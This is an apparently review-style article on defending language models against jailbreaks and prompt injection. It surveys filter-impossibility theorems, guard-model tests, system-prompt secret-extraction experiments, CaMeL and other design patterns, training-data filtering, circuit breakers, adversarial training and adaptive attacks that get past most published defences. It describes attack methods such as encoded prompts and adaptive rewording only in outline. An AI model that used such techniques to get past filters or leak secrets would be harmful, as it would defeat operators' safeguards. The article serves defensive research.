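The conference version also includes an experiment with two guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 2 (8 billion weights) and Google's ShieldGemma (2 billion). Ball and colleagues gave them 1,097 jailbreak prompts from a public collection. Prompts that passed went to one of three language models, and the same guard model then checked the answer.

| | Llama Guard 2 8B | ShieldGemma 2B |
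|---|---|---|
| Prompts that passed the input check | 34.37% | 79.49% |
| Answers to those prompts that passed the output check | 58.89% to 67.37% | 83.49% to 89.91% |
| Share of all 1,097 prompts that passed both checks | 20% to 23% | 66% to 71% |

The last row is the product of the other two. The guard models let many jailbreak prompts through, but the figures don't measure how much harm resulted. Ball and colleagues don't report checking whether the answers that passed were harmful. A guard model would be right to pass a vague or useless answer, even if the prompt was a jailbreak.

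Other developers had fine-tuned the three language models to answer harmful questions, so the test leaves out the refusals that a normal commercial model would add. It also includes no harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure how many honest users each filter would block.

The experiment doesn't test the theorem's computing gap either. Two of the three language models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, were smaller than Llama Guard 2. The jailbreak prompts contained no time-lock puzzles, so the guard models' mistakes were ordinary classification errors.

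A follow-up test used simple encodings to imitate a puzzle. Depending on the encoding, 66% to 88% of the encoded prompts passed Llama Guard 2, and 78% to 92% passed ShieldGemma. But the conversations that the guard models checked also contained the decoded prompt in plain text, so an inability to decode it can't explain why more prompts passed. The unusual format of the conversations may be the reason instead.

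Ball and colleagues then tried 60 of the most effective prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. They print two successes but give no overall success rate. One of the printed prompts asks for an advertisement, but the answer gives fairly ordinary advice on football betting, so they seem to have paired the answer with the wrong prompt.

### A small chance of bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, left filters aside and asked whether training can make a model safe against every prompt. They describe the model's output as a mixture of two components, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

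P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved component before the model reads a prompt. Reading the prompt shifts the weights, as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times more likely to come from the bad component than from the good one. After three sentences the components have about equal weight, and after four the bad one is ahead by 100 to 1. The prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so if training makes α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs one or two more sentences.

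The theorem assumes that the bad component's weight in the model, α, is above zero, that this component behaves badly on average whatever the prompt, and that its sentences always differ from the good component's by at least a fixed average amount. Under these assumptions, if training makes bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can still bring it back.

Researchers have no natural way to extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B chat and a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as substitutes. From these, they estimated that about three sentences would be enough to change the chat model's behaviour, which was close to what they observed.

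The theorem shows that a harmful prompt exists, but not that it would get past a filter. A filter might easily recognise a prompt made up of several sentences typical of bad behaviour.

### What escapes the proofs

These results mostly still apply when a model is deterministic. Glukhov and colleagues' proofs don't involve probabilities. In the main theorem by Ball and colleagues, the person writing the prompt makes the random choices, so the attack would still work if the model used greedy decoding. Quanta Magazine describes a version in which the attacker supplies the puzzle as the model's seed. An operator could block that version by fixing the seed, but this wouldn't block the theorem's version, which puts the puzzle in the wording of the prompt.

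Wolf and colleagues argue that greedy decoding wouldn't help either, because the whole probability distribution moves towards the bad component. This is plausible, but their theorem concerns average behaviour, and the most probable answer from a component that behaves badly on average could still be harmless.

The output-filter theorem is an exception, because it doesn't apply as stated to a deterministic model. It requires the ordinary model's answers to vary a great deal, since the puzzle has to be hidden in that variation. But determinism doesn't make the model's answers easier to judge. A business plan with hidden consequences is just as hard to assess if the model writes the same plan every time.

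The main theorem about input filters does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. Such a filter could check a deterministic model's answer in advance, provided it can recognise a forbidden one. Ball and colleagues object that an operator with a filter this powerful and trustworthy could use it in place of the model, and that the filter would also have to be made safe. But judging a prompt is a narrower task than answering it, and a mistake by the model causes harm only if the filter makes a mistake too. Marinov and Fitzgerald warn that attackers could still design prompts to fool the filter.

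Ball and colleagues also consider a model that shares a secret key with the attacker, or that publishes a key anyone can use to encrypt a request to it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a filter with as much computing power as the model then fails, because it lacks the key needed to decrypt the request.

The proofs also do not apply to filters that read a model's internal state, because they cover only filters that work from outside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to a model's weights. Glukhov and colleagues leave filters that read internal state out of their analysis and doubt that anyone could guarantee that such filters are reliable.

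Actions can be easier to control than text. Rice's theorem implies that no filter can predict, for every program, whether it will ever issue a refund, but a monitor can stop the refund when the program tries to issue it. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor enforces a rule exactly if it sees and can stop every action, and if an algorithm can decide whether a sequence of actions breaks the rule.

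The proofs also don't apply to a small set of permitted texts, but only if the operator restricts both the questions and the answers. If the bookshop permits only the answers "yes" and "no" but accepts any question, a customer can still extract the ending bit by bit. If it accepts only 30 approved questions, each with a fixed answer, the customer can learn nothing beyond those 30 answers. The shop can check all 30 together, because a customer who has read only some of them knows no more than one who has read them all. It therefore doesn't have to check each of the roughly one billion possible combinations, which is the kind of task that worries Glukhov and colleagues.

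## When does a fixed rule hold?

A fixed rule can hold when the thing it protects is finite and exactly known, and when ordinary code outside the model does the checking. For example, the bookshop knows every character of its staff discount code, and a short program can search each answer for it. The ending of a novel doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody can list all the sentences that reveal it. But even a discount code is hard to protect if the model has access to it and can write freely.

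### Guarding three secrets

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had one language model try to extract secrets from another. The defending model was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Its system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, contained an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. The attacking system ran on the same model and sent ten prompts per round. It rewrote the most successful prompts based on the answers and tried new strategies from a library of more than 40.

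Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Each answer received a score between 0 and 1. Every secret that appeared in full added 0.30, the assistant's name added 0.10, and each run of seven or more words copied from the system prompt added 0.05. In the longer tests, a campaign ended when an answer scored at least 0.9 or after 500 rounds.

| Defence | How it works | Round in which an answer scored 0.9 or more |
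|---|---|---|
| None | The model relies on its ordinary instructions | 9 |
| Input checks | Fixed patterns and a model-based classifier screen each prompt | 39 |
| Security rules | The system prompt forbids revealing secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy | The system prompt ranks its own rules above the user's | 247 |
| Sandwich | Security rules stand at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
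| All layers except the output filter | The defences above work together | Never; 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attacks |
| Output filter | Code blocks answers that contain strings from the system prompt | Never; no recorded leak |
| All layers | The output filter joins the other defences | Never; no recorded leak |

The weaker defences looked good in short tests. After 25 rounds, the worst leak from the sandwich defence was a fragment scoring 0.05, but by round 277 an answer had scored 0.95. The exact ranking of the defences is less certain, because each figure comes from a single campaign.

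Normal safety settings did not prevent the leaks. With only those settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, with an answer that contained all three secrets.

Deep and colleagues then ran three more 500-round campaigns against the output filter alone and three against all the layers together. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six campaigns of 5,000 attacks each would total 30,000. They conclude that operators must enforce security in application code, because a model under attack can't be relied on to enforce it.

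### Why the perfect score proves little

The output filter and the scoring program search for the same exact strings. If the model rewords or encodes a secret, the filter lets the answer through and the scoring program counts no leak. Deep and colleagues concede this near the end of their paper. The perfect score therefore confirms that the filter removes exact copies, as designed, but not that the attacker learned nothing.

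An unlimited number of answers could convey a secret, even though the list of secrets is finite. This undercuts the argument that output filtering works because it has a "finite output space" to check. The test of output filtering also used only single messages, so it didn't cover attackers who build up to a request over a conversation.

The scores also weaken the claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. When the team combined all the layers except the output filter, the worst answer scored 0.10, too low for any secret to have appeared in full. Six of the seven researchers list Swept AI as their affiliation. The company sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product by name.

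A better test would be whether the attacker can state the secret afterwards. A 2024 contest used this test. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers beat all 44 accepted defences at least once, even though defending teams could use code to filter the answers.

Exact matching has the same weakness when the protected text is much longer. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter meant to stop models from copying their training data. Whenever the next token would complete a listed sequence, the filter made the model choose another token. It stored the list in a compact form that never misses a listed sequence but occasionally blocks an unlisted one. A list of the repeated sequences in an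 800-gigabyte collection took up only 1.6 gigabytes.

The filter prevented exact copies, but the models then produced near copies with synonyms, different punctuation or spelling mistakes. In a separate measurement without the filter, the researchers found up to twice as much memorised text when they counted near copies as well as exact ones.

### Keeping the secret elsewhere

The most reliable way to stop a model from revealing a password is to keep the password out of its prompt. Deep and colleagues recommend moving sensitive operations to a separate service that the model can call. Suppose the bookshop's assistant looks up orders in a database. If the database password is in the prompt, any customer may find a way to extract it. A separate lookup service can hold the password instead, so that the assistant can only send a request such as "find order 1182" and read the reply.

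No wording can extract a password that the model has never received, but a customer may still persuade the assistant to look up somebody else's order. The service must therefore check which customer has logged in and return only that customer's orders. It can do this without interpreting the conversation, because the customer's account number and the order's owner are exact values in a database.

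Withholding information takes extra engineering and makes the assistant less flexible, since it can't answer questions about that information even when an answer would be harmless. This method also doesn't work for facts the model learned in training, such as the endings of famous novels.

### Why instructions and data mix

Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a bookshop's website inserts a customer's search text directly into a database command. A customer can then type text that the database treats as part of the command, an attack known as SQL injection. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's text separately. The database then treats the text as a value to search for, whatever it contains.

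David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in the centre's December 2025 statement *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data. A model receives the operator's instructions and the untrusted text as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can put tags around the untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, but the model may still follow an instruction inside it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

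He warns developers about filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises them to limit what the system can do after a successful attack, using safeguards that don't depend on a language model. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, the bookshop's assistant shouldn't be able to issue refunds while it reads emails from strangers.

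### Choosing from approved actions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an allow-list design called the "action-selector", in which the model translates a request into one of several predefined actions. Its example is a customer-service chatbot that can retrieve a link to the customer's last order or refer the customer to the settings for passwords or payments. The results of an action never return to the model, so text planted in them can't influence what the model does next.

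The bookshop could treat its 30 approved answers the same way. Customers could phrase their questions however they liked, and the model would pick the number of the best answer. Code would then deliver the text that staff had written. An attacker could make the model pick the wrong answer but couldn't make the system send text outside the approved 30. Customers whose questions those answers didn't cover would have to ask a person.

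A customer might still extract a novel's ending through the model's choice of answers, as with an assistant limited to "yes" and "no". The operator can prevent this by using a model that has no information about the ending, or by approving the questions as well as the answers.

The "plan-then-execute" design allows more complex tasks. The model lists the steps before it reads any untrusted text, and code prevents it from adding steps later. Suppose the bookshop's manager asks an assistant to summarise today's reviews and email the summary to a publisher. An instruction hidden in a review can distort the summary, but it can't make the assistant issue a refund, because the plan contains no refund. The assistant also can't change its plan even when it has a good reason to, such as a review reporting a dangerous fault in a product.

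### Separating the planner from the reader

A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that pass between its steps. If the manager asks the assistant to reply to the address given in a review, an attacker who wrote the review chooses where the email goes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this problem with a system called CaMeL. The system builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text.

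CaMeL works in four steps, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe:

1. A privileged model reads only the trusted user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs.
3. An interpreter, the ordinary software that runs the program, labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
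4. Before every action, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's rules.

The bookshop could have a rule that customer data may go only to addresses the manager supplied. If an attacker's review contains another address, that address is labelled as coming from the review, and the interpreter blocks the email. It doesn't have to recognise the attack or understand the review. Confining the assistant to certain programs would be weaker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an assistant with permission to send email can still send private data in a plausible message.

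*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo test set, with comparable performance on the tasks. CaMeL's guarantee depends on the operator's rules and on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that the interpreter's use of Python makes it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow, partly because errors can change which steps a program runs.

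CaMeL also assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy. It protects the manager from a malicious reviewer, but it isn't designed to stop the manager from asking for something forbidden. The operator of a public chatbot still has to limit each customer's privileges.

### Answers that fit a form

Strict separation makes some tasks impossible. An assistant can't choose a good book if no information from the reviews can reach its planner. A compromise is to let the quarantined model pass on information in a restricted form.

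The operator can define this form with a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. As the model writes, the server masks every token that can't lead to a valid string. This reverses the token ban from the earlier bookshop example, because the server permits a few continuations and excludes the rest. If the grammar allows only a whole number from 0 to 10, the model can't add an explanation or an instruction, whatever the review contains.

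Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested this idea on three assistants, using the structured-output features that most model providers offer. They allowed numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. Their shopping assistant reduced each review to two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. Only 11 × 11 = 121 pairs are possible, and none can contain a written instruction. Code then passed on the median scores and the number of reviews.

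The calendar assistant received only meeting times from a fixed set of slots. The bug-fixing assistant received file and line numbers, along with categories such as "logic flaw", instead of the original bug report.

| Assistant | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
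| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The loss of usefulness depended on how much the task relied on free text. Review scores and meeting times fit easily into a form, and the first two assistants remained as useful as before. Bug reports often include explanations that can't be reduced to line numbers, and the third assistant fixed about a third fewer bugs. Designing the form also took considerable trial and error.

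The zeros come from experiments that each tested one planted instruction, such as a command to create an unwanted file. The design is stronger evidence, because an instruction can't pass through a channel that carries only a few permitted values. But those values can be false. A dishonest reviewer can still get a high score for a bad book, and a misleading bug report can lead the assistant to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues treat this deception as a separate problem. They also limit how many values the quarantined model can send, since a long enough list of numbers could encode text.

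### Removing what the routes lead to

Filters try to block the many prompts that lead to a forbidden answer. If the model has never learned the information in that answer, rewording the prompt can't retrieve it. A developer can try to keep the model from learning it by removing the relevant texts from the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two entries from a list of technical terms, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version sent flagged documents from the final stage of training to a classifier, which restored some of them. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

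A word list has a poor record against prompts, but it can work on training documents because their writers weren't rewording them to get past the filter. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities on standard tests, though they caution that removing so much data might have effects those tests don't detect.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one type of test about the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as many as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after ordinary training. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, but they expect good training material to be hard for an attacker to obtain.

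The protection failed when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which the filtered models could use just as well as ordinary models could. A second defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the dangerous subject, prevented this in the tests. No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data by token instead of by document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training program either ignored them when adjusting the weights or replaced them with a placeholder. A page about farming could lose a sentence about food poisoning and keep the rest.

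After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text as badly as an unfiltered model would if trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging, but the largest commercial models are far bigger than any in the experiment. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

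The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, models with the placeholder refused them about twice as often as unfiltered ones, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. But they were poor at distinguishing medical subjects, so a developer couldn't easily permit neurology and forbid infectious disease.

Developers of new models don't always filter for specific harms. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam removed sexual content and sensitive personal data but deferred filtering for specific harms to future training.

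### Harms without a list

Removing knowledge works best when a harm depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works less well for general tendencies, such as insulting people or trying to comply with any request. Two other groups filtered toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. A model doesn't need rare knowledge to insult someone, because it can assemble an insult from words it has seen in thousands of harmless sentences.

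Fixed rules can't reliably detect fraud, manipulation or bad advice, because these depend on what a text means. A bookshop can restrict who its assistant emails, but a list of approved recipients can't show whether a message is misleading. The shop can also cap refunds at £20, but it can't list every false story that might persuade the assistant to grant one. The same harmful meaning can be worded in unlimited ways, and proofs about filters show that no test can correctly judge the meaning of every text.

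Whether a text is harmful can also depend on who reads it. The same description of a drug's effects may help both a nurse and a poisoner, so removing it from training to hinder the poisoner also withholds it from the nurse. David C advises that a system may not be a good use for a language model if it can't tolerate the risk that remains after its operator has restricted its actions.

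## Can adversarial training close the routes that lists leave open?

When a harm depends on meaning, nobody can write a fixed rule for it, but a developer can show a model examples. Because a trained model can generalise, a few examples may teach it to handle unlisted wordings that a blocklist would miss. Similarly, a new bookshop employee who has heard some sly questions about endings will usually recognise the next one. Adversarial training uses this ability by repeatedly finding inputs that make the model fail and training the model on them.

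Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that developers don't need to find every input that could lead to a harmful output, as long as their training covers a well-defined set of harmful outputs. If they are right, the number of routes to a behaviour matters much less, because training can act where the routes meet.

### Training against the worst case

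Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its responses are. Ordinary training reduces the average loss on the examples as they stand. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an attacker change each example first. In slightly adapted notation, their objective is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

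Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for the correct response and L for the loss. S(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker may make from x, and E is the average over all examples. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches S(x) for the input with the highest loss. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

Suppose the bookshop trains its assistant to decline requests for the ending. If the assistant declines a request with probability p, the loss is −ln p. The figures below are invented.

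| Wording | Chance of declining before | Loss before | Chance of declining after one update | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me how the novel ends" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| "Show me how this story ends" | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| "Will I need tissues for the last page?" | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| "Does the heroine make it to the final chapter?" | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

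The inner step picks the question about the heroine, and the outer step makes the assistant more likely to decline it. The assistant also becomes more likely to decline the other wordings, even though the update didn't use them, whereas a blocklist doesn't generalise this way. In the next round, the inner step picks the question about tissues. The training examples must also include harmless questions that the assistant should answer, because otherwise it could reduce its loss to zero by declining everything.

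### Which changes should count?

The choice of S(x) determines what the model learns. For pictures, researchers usually let the attacker change every pixel by up to a small fixed amount, so that a person still sees the same picture. A program can search S(x) by moving each pixel in the direction that raises the loss and pulling back any that move past the limit.

This search might miss the most damaging change to a picture. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, so changes that do much more damage are at least hard to find this way. Their best networks correctly classified over 89% of attacked handwritten digits, but only 46% of attacked pictures in CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs.

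Language has no equivalent of a small change to a pixel. Ideally, the set S("Tell me how the novel ends") would contain every wording that asks for the ending and nothing else. The assistant may learn to resist only a narrow type of attack if the set is too small, and it learns to decline harmless questions if the set is too large. For example, a rule that lets the attacker replace any two words would add "Tell me how the refund works" to the set.

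In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out that a safety policy can settle whether a particular rewording still asks for something forbidden, but that developers can't efficiently explore all the rewordings in advance. The researchers compare the result to whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones.

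The search is also harder with words than with pixels. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known automated method takes 500 steps of 512 model queries each to find a single string of 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries, which helps explain why developers often train on a stock of old attacks instead of searching for new ones.

### People as the search procedure

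Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, used people for the inner step. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they had one model continue a story by a sentence and trained a second model, a classifier, to reject any sentence that described an injury to a character. Contractors could write anything that described an injury and got past the classifier.

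The researchers trained the classifier on three kinds of attack in turn. Contractors wrote the first attacks by hand, a language model paraphrased them, and contractors then wrote more with a tool that suggested replacement words. These attacks made up 18,910 of the 166,210 training examples.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
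| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The classifier became harder to attack, but its error rate on ordinary stories didn't measurably change. Most of the remaining failures that contractors found were borderline cases, such as a death that the text only implied. The researchers could still produce blatant failures with the same tool, so the time contractors took may reflect their tactics more than how hard the worst failures were to find. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that training had left old faults in place and hadn't created new ones.

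The low error rate depended on a very strict threshold. The classifier rejected any sentence it scored as more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury, so it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. This didn't spoil the stories, because the first model could write another sentence. With greedy decoding, a model produces only one draft for each prompt. The bookshop also can't reject a quarter of its customers' harmless questions and wait for them to ask others.

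### Training on the internal state

Zou and colleagues' circuit breaker method trains a model without searching for attacks. It uses one set of texts with harmful answers and another of ordinary conversations. On the ordinary texts, training keeps the model's internal state close to the original model's. On the harmful texts, it reduces the cosine similarity between the two models' states. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. When the trained model starts to write something harmful, its state should no longer let it continue the answer, so it refuses or writes nonsense.

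The table shows their attack success rates for three versions of Mistral 7B. One was adversarially trained against a search for gibberish strings.

| Attack | Refusal training only | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a string of gibberish | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| A harmful answer already begun for the model | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Rewording by a language model that learns from refusals | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
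| Average of nine attacks and a test without an attack | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated the attack used in training but had little effect on attacks that relied on rewording. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the models also differed in their other training. Circuit breakers defended better against most attacks and reduced quality less. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the model with refusal training scored 7.60, the one with circuit breakers 7.53 and the adversarially trained one 6.00.

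A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reported an attack with a 100% success rate against circuit-breaker models. The attack directly changed the numbers that represent the input, which a customer typing a question can't do, and Schwinn notes that the result might not carry over to ordinary attacks.

Latent adversarial training, also from 2024, keeps the inner step but uses it to search for damaging changes to the model's internal state. S(x) then becomes a range of numbers, as it is for pictures. This makes the search easier, but the range may include changes that no prompt could cause and may leave out some that a prompt could cause.

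### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A defence can pass a fixed test, which replays stored attacks, and still fail in use against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes tactics in response. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

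All three defences that relied on training failed. MetaSecAlign is a Llama model trained to ignore planted instructions. Its developers had reported that 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the test set for assistants that use tools, succeeded against it, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against circuit breakers, attacks succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The third defence, StruQ, failed in every case tested.

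The next table shows the results when Nasr and colleagues put other defences around Gemini 2.5 Pro. Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard are detectors, trained classifiers that check text for attacks. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and checks for suspicious repetition of actions from the first run.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
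|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Marking text by source | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted best, but the assistant completed only about half as many tasks with it as with no defence. None of the fixed attacks had succeeded against MELON or PIGuard.

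More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and every challenge was beaten by at least one contestant. In the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, the contestants collectively succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

Counting a challenge as broken after a single success hides large differences in difficulty. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of contest entries succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. The contestants differed in skill and persistence, so these rates are a poor guide to the effect of any one defence.

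### What the attacks leave open

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave their attackers ample resources. The automated search could send 800 queries per scenario, although it usually needed far fewer. Against detectors, it also had access to their confidence scores, whereas an outsider normally learns only whether a message got through. The contestants still beat the defences with less information. The researchers left out designs that fix an assistant's plan before it reads untrusted text, because most of the attacks would have been certain to fail against them.

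The result also doesn't refute the min–max method, because the three trained defences had learned from attacks that were weak or prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues write that training has produced meaningful robustness only when it optimises the attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack it used. But one of their results does count somewhat against the method. Data Sentinel, a detector for planted instructions, was trained with a min–max objective, and the adaptive attack got past it in every case. The inner step of its training had evidently not covered the wordings that the attacker found.

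Some newer work includes adaptive attackers from the start. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes training a new attacker against each combination of model and defence, using 15 forbidden behaviours, and then testing it on 85 others. On fixed templates, the paper's defence reduced the attack success rate from 62.6% to zero for Qwen3-8B and from 73.5% to 11.2% for a small Gemma model. Given the results for MELON and PIGuard, a zero on fixed templates is weak evidence by itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) still describes inputs designed to cause errors as an unsolved problem in machine learning.

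### Larger models and more training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, optimised attacks during training. They trained classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights for tasks such as recognising spam. The attacker could add ten tokens, chosen by an automated search, to the end of a text.

Size alone did not reliably protect a model. On film reviews, the search fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth its size.

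Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers added 200 attacks designed against the current model and retrained it. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. The models also resisted a longer search of the same kind.

Howe and colleagues then moved the extra tokens. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the tokens came nine-tenths of the way through the text, but no model resisted reliably when they came at the beginning. The models had learned more than a list of endings, but not the general rule that irrelevant tokens don't turn spam into ordinary email.

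The researchers also found that, at every model size, when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate with less than twice as much computing power as before. For illustration, suppose the computing power an attacker needs grows with the square root of the defender's. If the defender then uses 100 times as much, the attacker needs only ten times as much.

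The defender has two advantages. Larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues think that defence could eventually take less computing power than attack if this trend continues. The defender also trains once, while this attacker has to repeat the computation for every text. In one spam test, an attack that used a millionth of the computing power of the model's original training worked half the time. Adversarial training that used as much computing power as ten such attacks reduced the success rate to under 10%. But these results come from classification tasks with a clear right answer, and the forecast about larger models is an extrapolation.

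### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether writing more helps models resist attacks. They used two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks.

Letting the model reason for longer helped when the rule was clear. In one task, the model had to solve a sum and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it answer "42". The attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model's reasoning time increased.

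Longer reasoning helped little when the rule was unclear. An automated attacker that reworded harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the grading than to the model. The attacker usually removed any sign of a harmful purpose, and OpenAI's policy may allow an answer to the reworded question. Developers face the same difficulty when they define S(x), because it isn't always clear whether a reworded request still asks for what is forbidden.

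Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning-time settings, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. These averages are rough because each is based on only 20 successful prompts.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that smaller open models benefit from longer reasoning too, but that it made all the models they tested less robust if the attacker could read the intermediate steps. Longer reasoning gives forbidden material more places to appear. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, for example through adversarial training, so it may work better alongside such training than in place of it.

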